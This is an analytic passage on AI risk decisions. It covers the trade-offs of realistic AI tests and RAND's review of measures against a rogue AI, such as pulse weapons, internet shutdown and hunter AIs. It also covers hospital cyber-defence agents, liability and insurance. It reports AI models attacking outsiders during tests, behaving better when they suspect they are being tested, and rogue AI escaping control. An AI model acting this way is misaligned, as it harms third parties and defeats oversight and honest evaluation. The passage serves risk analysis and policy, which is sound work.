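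AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but more often remarked that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Suppose a newer model attacks in 5% of runs and suspects a test in half of them. If it never attacks when it suspects a test, it attacks in 10% of the remaining runs, and that 10% is the better estimate of how often it would attack in real work.

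AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic notified everyone affected by its models' attacks and expanded its search of old transcripts more than three-thousandfold. It had not yet examined the AISI transcripts when it published its risk report in August, so its "low" rating did not account for what the nine runs might show.

### The price of a realistic test

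More realistic tests are more informative but also more dangerous. Real websites and people are hard to imitate, and a model that detects the imitation may behave better than it otherwise would. Testers therefore have to trade off how much they learn against how well they protect outsiders.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous tendency, and finding it before release would save $500 million. All the figures here are invented.

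| | Isolated test | Test with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the tendency if it exists | 60% | 70% |
| Expected benefit | $30 million | $35 million |
| Chance of a serious attack on outsiders | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected harm, at $200 million per attack | $1 million | $10 million |
| Difference | $29 million | $25 million |

Both tests are far better than no test. The connected one does much more good than harm, but it is still the wrong choice because it adds $5 million of benefit and $9 million of harm compared with the other test. Developers who defend a risky test by pointing to what they learned from it are usually comparing it with no test, when they should compare it with the safest test from which they would have learned nearly the same thing.

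The incidents suggest that isolation may fail in more than the assumed 0.5% of tests. Anthropic believed that its partner's tests had no internet connection, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be unable to communicate. If isolation fails in 3% of tests, the two options come out almost equal, at $24 million and $25 million. The better investment is then a second barrier that would hold if the first failed, which would push the curve outwards as the smart airbag did.

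Who pays for an accident affects which test a developer chooses. The developer gets some of the benefits of a test, while a company like Hugging Face suffers the damage from an attack without having agreed to the experiment. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation yet.

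If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to isolate their tests, but they might also run fewer of them. Liability works better if it covers both accidents during testing and harm from tendencies the developer never looked for. A company that pays only for the accidents can save money by not looking.

### Weapons against an AI out of control

Monitors and tests are meant to keep an AI from escaping human control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, considers what the United States could do if these safeguards failed. He imagines an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without people to maintain it, and threatens humanity or the American government. He looks only at measures that one country could take quickly and alone and that could have a worldwide effect. He therefore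 leaves out more modest measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would usually be better when they were enough.

| Measure | What would have to be true | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | The pulses disable the AI's hardware, there are enough weapons, people suffer less than the AI does, and no other nuclear power retaliates | Loss of electricity, computers and communications over large areas, and possibly nuclear war |
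| Shutting down the internet | The United States gains control of many organisations at once, and the AI cannot find other routes | Disruption of finance, emergency services, industry and armed forces |
| "Digital vermin", programs that spread and use up the computing power the AI needs | The programs adapt faster than the AI can remove them | Widespread loss of computing, perhaps for a long time |
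| "Hunter/killer AI" that finds the rogue AI and deletes it | The hunter is strong enough to win and stays under human control | A second AI out of control |

Vermeer doubts that the pulse would work. Ordinary building materials weaken it considerably, and a windowless building with metal walls, much like a data centre, cuts its strength to a tenth. The only way to find out how much real equipment would survive would be to set off such a weapon. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The launch would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other governments.

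The pulse could fail even if it hurt the AI, because people would need the same electricity and communications to keep fighting it. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of defeating the AI by other means. The pulse has a 10% chance of destroying it at once, but otherwise reduces the chance of defeating it later to 20%. The overall chance with the pulse is

10% + 90% × 20% = 28%,

which is lower than before, and that is without counting a single death from the loss of power.

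Turning off the internet is less destructive but may be impossible. The network has no central switch, since its designers built it to work around broken connections. One approach is to take down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States, which makes this the most practical option. But copies of the directory elsewhere would keep most of the internet working for about a day, and the AI could store the addresses it needed. Vermeer points out that names exist for people's convenience. Making the largest network companies stop directing traffic would require control of many foreign firms. Physically disconnecting everything would mean closing more than a thousand exchange points and cutting over 600 undersea cables, and would still leave private links and satellites.

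Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from computers all over the world and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work than the other measures, though he calls them highly speculative. A defensive AI that hunts the rogue one could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from defended machines. His main worry is that the hunter may not be able to be both strong and obedient. It might lose if it has to follow strict limits that the rogue AI ignores, but without those limits it might become the next rogue AI. Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, also became a problem itself, even though it was not an AI.

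Suppose a hunter that escaped control would be as bad as the AI it was chasing, and take some invented probabilities.

| | Hunter with few limits | Hunter with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it stops the rogue AI | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that it escapes control | 5% | 1% |
| Break-even probability that the rogue AI would cause a catastrophe | about 15% | about 17% |
| Chance of a catastrophe if the rogue AI would otherwise be certain to cause one | about 72% | about 95% |

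The strict limits make the hunter five times less likely to escape but six times less likely to win, so the case for using it gets slightly weaker. Tighter control helps only if it reduces the chance of escape by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of winning. Given the break-even point, a vague suspicion doesn't justify releasing either hunter.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the hunter's chance of escaping is unrelated to whatever went wrong with the first AI. In an emergency, the quickest way to get a strong hunter would be to adapt the best model available, which might be a close relative of the one that escaped. If a training flaw caused the first escape, the hunter could well have the same flaw. With a 30% chance of escaping, the less restricted hunter would break even only if a catastrophe was about 59% likely without it.

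Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin an off switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but he notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. He therefore treats it as optional, since stopping the AI could matter more than recovering afterwards. Leaving it out makes sense if the threat really is to human survival, but it would be a terrible choice if the alarm were false, because people would have no way to recall the programs.

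Vermeer concludes that the existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable or effective, even for a government willing to accept severe damage, and that countries would do better to plan together beforehand so they can act quickly and locally in many places at once. Vermeer also concludes that preventing such a crisis is all the more important because there may be no good way to end one. This last point strengthens the case for effective monitors and tests, but it is not evidence that the present ones are effective.

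### Responding before anyone knows who attacked

A government may also have to choose a response without knowing that an AI is responsible. RAND explored this problem in an exercise run four times, with different groups, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The players included analysts and current and former officials, who played the US president's senior security advisers.

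In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems everywhere and had begun to take over factories.

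The players' preferred response depended on who they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so misidentifying the attacker could start a war with the country whose help the government most needed.

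The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The table compares such a response with the two bolder ones, using invented losses on an arbitrary scale.

| Response | Loss if China attacked | Loss if a rogue AI attacked |
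|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 80 | 30 |
| Take no-regret measures and investigate | 50 | 50 |

Investigating, the no-regret response, is best while the probability that China attacked is between 40% and 62.5%. The government should mobilise above that range and cooperate below it. But if investigating gives the attacker time to do more damage, so that the loss from it rises from 50 to 60, it is no longer the best response at any probability. Fear of further attacks inclined the players towards more aggressive action, even when that action would itself be disruptive.

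They therefore wanted a faster way to identify the attacker, which would need people who can analyse an unfamiliar AI at short notice. Most of those people work for private companies. They also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk without shutting down everything, but they did not know which systems those were, whether the government could turn them off, or how doing so would affect wider society. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and other machines. This raised objections about civil rights and security, because whoever controls the switches could also disable the machines when there is no emergency.

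The exercise is mainly useful as evidence of what officials would want to know, and a government could collect most of that information in advance. It cannot show which response would work, because it consisted of only four two-hour sessions, RAND wrote the scenario, and the players did not face the consequences of their decisions.

Officials also have no agreed threshold for acting. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that the AI industry's safety plans don't clearly define when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Waiting for certainty may therefore leave a government with only the most destructive measures, but if it acts on the first alarm, it may shut down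 hospitals and power stations because of an ordinary software fault.

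## Setting limits, approving and withdrawing a defence

Hospital managers buying an AI agent have more time than officials in an emergency, who may have only hours to choose a response. Before the managers switch the agent on, they can decide what it may do, how they will check it and when they will remove it. These decisions matter most when 200 groups use the same agent, because a shared fault then costs each group $60 million and the agent does more harm than good.

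### What each limit gives up

In that calculation, the agent costs each group $0.5 million a year more than it saves. Suppose every shutdown comes from a bad update. In 1% of years an update crashes the servers, and in 4% a new detection rule makes the agent disconnect healthy machines everywhere. The table shows how different measures would change the result, again with invented figures.

| Measure | Effect on failures | Attack losses averted | Yearly gain per group |
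|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Bad updates reach all 200 groups | 60% | −$0.5 million |
| Staged rollout | Ten groups catch 80% of crashes and half the bad rules | 57% | $1.0 million |
| Limit on disconnections per hour | A bad rule costs $15 million | 50% | $0.8 million |
| Human approval of every disconnection | Only crashes remain | 40% | $0.9 million |
| Second supplier for half the groups | A shutdown costs $20 million | 60%, for $0.2 million more | $1.3 million |
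| Rehearsed recovery | A shutdown costs $40 million | 60% of a smaller loss | −$0.1 million |
| Off switch | A bad rule costs $30 million | 56% | $0.5 million |
| Expiry date | No change until it expires | 60% | −$0.5 million |

In a staged rollout, the supplier sends each update to ten groups, waits a few days and then sends it to the rest. Meanwhile, the other 190 groups face new kinds of attack with old rules. The ten also suffer most of the bad updates, so they gain only about $0.6 million each. The supplier could pay them or rotate the role. It should also choose groups with varied equipment, because a fault that crashes one machine in a hundred has a 95% chance of appearing among 300 machines, but only if they include the kind of machine it affects. A few days' wait will also miss a fault that has no effect for months, like the one that caused Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

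An hourly limit on disconnections gives staff time to notice a mistake before the agent has disconnected everything. But fast ransomware may infect more machines than the agent is allowed to disconnect, and an attacker could use up the limit by triggering false alarms. Human approval stops more mistakes, if people read what they approve, but it also delays every correct disconnection.

Using two suppliers works better than any other single measure, but no group can arrange it alone. If every group picks the product with the best record, they may all pick the same one. A health authority would have to coordinate the purchases and check that the two products don't rely on the same model.

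Jackson (2026) argues for rehearsed recovery in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, however good the safety devices. In the example, staff who have practised working on paper and restoring computers reduce the loss from a shutdown to $40 million. They also reduce the loss from an attack, from $50 million to $40 million, so the agent has less to prevent and still fails the comparison. Even without the agent, the drills would save each group $1 million a year in expected attack losses, so the managers should probably buy them first and include them in the baseline.

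An off switch can stop an agent from disconnecting more machines, but it cannot restart servers that have crashed. After CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, staff still had to repair many machines by hand. Staff must also be able to reach the switch when the network is down, without leaving it open to intruders.

If the agent's permission to act has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether to renew it. Without an expiry date, a defence can continue for years despite obvious flaws, as BioWatch has. But permission could lapse during an attack because a manager forgot to renew it, so it would be safer for the agent to go back to only making recommendations on that date than to switch off.

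Combining staged rollout with the hourly limit gives a gain of about $1.4 million, much less than the two improvements added together, because both measures prevent some of the same losses. If the group then requires approval for every disconnection, the gain falls to $1.2 million, since few wrongful disconnections are left to prevent and the delays cost as much as before. Requiring approval only for servers and machines attached to patients might still be worthwhile.

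### How much a trial can prove

The managers may want to see the agent work before they approve it. If it has a chance *r* of a harmful shutdown each year, and the years are independent, the probability of *n* years without one is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

The chance of seeing no failures in *n* years falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. A record of *n* years without a failure would therefore be surprising if the true rate were above 3/*n*. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on what the managers knew beforehand.

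| Yearly failure rate to rule out | System-years needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (break-even for the original agent) | 24 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

A system-year is one installation running for one year. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the managers would need about 95 system-years to show that the rate was below 5%.

If 60 hospitals all receive the same updates, a bad update would disrupt all of them, so a year without one counts as only one observation. It would count as 60 system-years only if the hospitals' failures were independent. One observation rules out only an annual failure rate above 95%. (The 3/*n* rule is too rough for so small a number.) Counting updates instead of years doesn't help. After 250 harmless updates in a year, the upper bound is 1.2% per update, which at 250 updates a year is still consistent with an average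 of three failures a year.

The trial does provide evidence about local faults, such as incompatibility with one hospital's old equipment. That evidence becomes less relevant if the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model, which in many ways starts a new trial.

Showing that a disastrous failure is rarer than one in a thousand a year would take about 3,000 independent years of experience, which no supplier is likely to collect. A trial can more easily show that failures stay small. The supplier could plant 60 different faults in updates on test machines and see whether its checks catch them. If they catch all 60, the same rule (three divided by the number of tests) suggests that they miss fewer than 5% of faults of that kind.

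### The approval document

A written approval lets someone who was not involved in the purchase check the reasoning. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The hospitals' document could fit on a page or two.

| Part | Entry for the hospitals' agent |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Present software, night cover, backups and recovery drills; a 10% yearly chance of a damaging attack |
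| Alternatives | No agent; an agent that only recommends; a year's delay; a second supplier |
| Break-even figure | With staged rollout and an hourly limit, a 4% yearly chance of an attack |
| Worst credible failure | An update passes the first ten groups and then disables all 200, at a total cost of $12 billion |
| Who bears it | The groups, their patients, ambulance services and other hospitals |
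| Withdrawal conditions | Two wrongful server disconnections in a month, any shutdown, or an update that skips the first stage |

A failure is credible if somebody can describe its steps, even when it requires two safeguards to fail together. The analyst should give a range and a source for each figure so that a reviewer can tell measurements from guesses.

### When to withdraw a defence

Managers should write the withdrawal conditions before they buy the agent, because after an accident the people who chose the agent have a reason to blame bad luck. A useful condition specifies an event that staff can observe, the person who must act and what that person must do.

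A single failure can be enough to justify withdrawing a defence. Suppose the six hospitals are the agent's only users, and their managers think there is an 80% chance that its yearly shutdown rate is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. Their average estimate is 8%. If a shutdown happens in the first year, the two rates become equally likely and the average rises to 12.5%, the rate at which the original agent stops being worth buying.

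Suspending the agent while engineers look for the cause usually costs little. With staged rollout and the hourly limit, each group loses about $45,000 in expected protection for each week the agent is suspended. If a second shared shutdown would cost $60 million, suspension is worthwhile when the chance of one that week exceeds about 0.08%. Engineers should therefore be able to suspend the agent without first proving that it is faulty.

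Stopping an AI model that millions of people use is more disruptive, so more procedure is reasonable. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that has since changed, would have let the government restrict a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The developer could have asked for a quick hearing, where the government would have had to justify its order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Congress would also have received a copy of every order.

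Withdrawal is safer in stages. The hospitals could first remove the agent's power over servers, then all its power to act alone, and finally the software. A hospital group that stopped paying for night cover when it installed the agent will be less protected after removing it than it was before installing it. The approval should therefore require the group to keep the old protections for a trial period, or set aside money to restore them.

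### Errors a reviewer can find

Suppose a supplier says that its agent stopped 4,000 attacks on 200 hospital groups last year, catches 95% of ransomware and has run for 500 customer-years without an outage. These claims can all be true and still be weak evidence for buying the agent.

If each group has a 10% yearly chance of a damaging attack, the 200 groups would have suffered about 20 such attacks without the agent, so at most about 20 of the 4,000 could have mattered much. A reviewer should ask what proportion of ransomware the agent catches after the hospitals' present software has missed it. That proportion may be far below 95%. The 500 customer-years may be 200 customers receiving the same updates for two and a half years, which would rule out only a shared failure rate above about 70% a year.

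Other errors are easier to find by recalculating. If the estimate multiplies together factors for several safeguards, the reviewer can remove each factor that rests on an assumption and see whether the decision changes. Removing such factors from Fouchier's estimate for his flu laboratory would raise the estimated risk about 200,000-fold.

Double counting is harder to see. A document may count the detection of attacks that night staff already detect as a benefit of the agent, then also count the savings from dismissing those staff. To find this, the reviewer has to trace each benefit back to the baseline. The reviewer can also look for omissions. If the document has thirty pages on attackers and one paragraph on the agent's failures, the estimate of the failures is probably the weaker one. If it compares the agent only with having no agent, the reviewer should ask for figures on the nearest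 weaker version of the agent.

### Who should decide

These checks help little if the people making the decision don't bear the losses. Suppose a group bears the whole $50 million loss from an attack but only $20 million of the $60 million loss from a shared shutdown, while patients, ambulance services and other hospitals bear the rest. The group would gain $1.5 million a year from the agent without limits, but there would be a net loss of $0.5 million a year once everyone's losses are counted. If all 200 groups bought it, each acting in its own interest, society would be $100 million a year worse off.

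Consent matters as well as the total risk. Wiener observes that workers who clean up toxic waste may take on their risk more voluntarily than people who live beside it, and so may be better compensated in advance. A patient in an ambulance has no say in the hospital managers' decision to rely on the agent.

The decision should therefore go to a body that is accountable for both kinds of loss. The group's managers can decide on an agent whose failures would stay inside their hospitals. If a failure would fill the emergency departments of neighbouring hospitals, a regional health authority should also have to agree. An agent that could disable 200 groups at once should need a national regulator's approval. A regulator has a bias too, because people will blame it for approving an agent that fails, but rarely for rejecting one that would have stopped an attack. It should therefore have to publish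 its estimates of the losses an agent could cause and the losses it could prevent.

Alternatively, the government could leave the decision to the group and charge it for the expected harm to outsiders. In the example, the charge would be $2 million a year (5% × $40 million), and the group would no longer buy the agent without limits. Staged rollout would cut the charge to about $0.9 million, so the group would save $1.1 million by accepting a delay that costs it $0.15 million in protection.

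### Pricing risk through insurance

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed charges of this kind for dangerous biological research. They thought the steps leading to a laboratory accident were much easier to estimate than the value of a future discovery. A government would therefore put a price on only the risk and add it to the cost of the research grant. Scientists would still judge whether the work was worth its cost.

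Compulsory liability insurance could set the price. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money, so it has a reason to estimate carefully. It can also charge less to laboratories with safer equipment. The law would have to make laboratories liable even when nobody could prove negligence. After foot-and-mouth virus escaped at Pirbright in 2007, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food.

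Liability without insurance would often fail, because a university or company can't pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". If the hospitals' supplier has $2 billion to pay claims and a shared failure costs $12 billion, others bear five-sixths of the loss, and the supplier has too little reason to prevent it.

A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest an explicit cap on liability, with regulators responsible for the most extreme risks. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. The operators must now share more than $10 billion of further costs, but they don't have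 to set the money aside in advance, so one large accident could strain the whole industry. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, might be a safer source of funds.

Insurance can also make a laboratory careless, since someone else pays for its accidents. A large excess, the part of each claim that the laboratory pays itself, would reduce this carelessness. If premiums rise after every reported accident, laboratories may stop reporting them, so one option in the proposal is to forbid such increases. Claims would also be hard to settle when a laboratory's published results had helped a terrorist, because the victims would have to prove the connection.

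For misuse of that kind, Farquhar and colleagues prefer a charge set by a central body, which can collect it without waiting for a court to decide who caused the harm. But such a body has no profits at stake and may give in to political pressure.

Neither method settles the disagreement about the size of the risk. At $10 million per life, the charge for one year of a flu laboratory's work would be about $400,000 on Fouchier's estimate (if an escape killed 1.4 billion people), $164 million on Klotz's and at least $20 billion on Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Most projects could afford $400,000, but none could afford $20 billion. Pricing works best for failures with enough claims for insurers to learn from, such as local failures of the hospitals' agent, and worst for a shared failure that has never happened.

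*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a market for AI insurance. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that the leading AI companies insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Companies with their own money at stake would have good reason to inspect each other, but a fault common to their models could produce claims against all of them at once.

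### Liability in the draft SAFE AI Act

American politicians disagree about how much AI developers should pay. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration supports using legal liability to enforce AI safety, which will lead to disputes over who pays. The proposals differ mainly in what a victim would have to prove.

| Proposal | Effect on liability |
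|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress | Developers pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan | Third parties can sue developers more easily |
| Model state law from an advocacy group | Developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or a defect |
| SB3444, an Illinois bill | Limits liability for critical harms if the developer was not reckless and published its safety plans |

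Hashim, Irwin and Ford call the SAFE AI Act's liability rules ambitious in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a dangerous model. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The outline adds civil penalties and lets states pass stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill had one Republican sponsor in early December 2026 and was not yet law.

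The other proposals in the table come from Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), the Future of Life Institute (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act's rule fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. The rule is harder to apply to the hospitals. If the agent mistakenly blocked another hospital's computers, that hospital would be a third party. The groups that bought the agent might not count as third parties, so who paid them could still depend on their contracts. A court might also treat an update that crashes a server as an ordinary software fault rather than an action by a model.

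Strict liability would work well for the shared agent if the supplier could pay the claims. Without limits on the agent, the supplier would have to charge each group $3.5 million a year to cover the running cost and expected claims, and no group would pay that for $3 million of protection. With a staged rollout and an hourly limit, the supplier could charge about $0.9 million for protection worth $2.35 million. The Illinois approach gives a careful supplier less reason to add those limits, because outsiders would bear much of the loss unless the supplier had been reckless.

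Liability can also discourage a good defence. If the agent stops ransomware from spreading to hospitals that never bought the agent, the supplier earns nothing from them but must still pay if the agent harms them. When most of the benefit goes to non-customers, a government may need to subsidise the defence as well as charge the supplier for failures.
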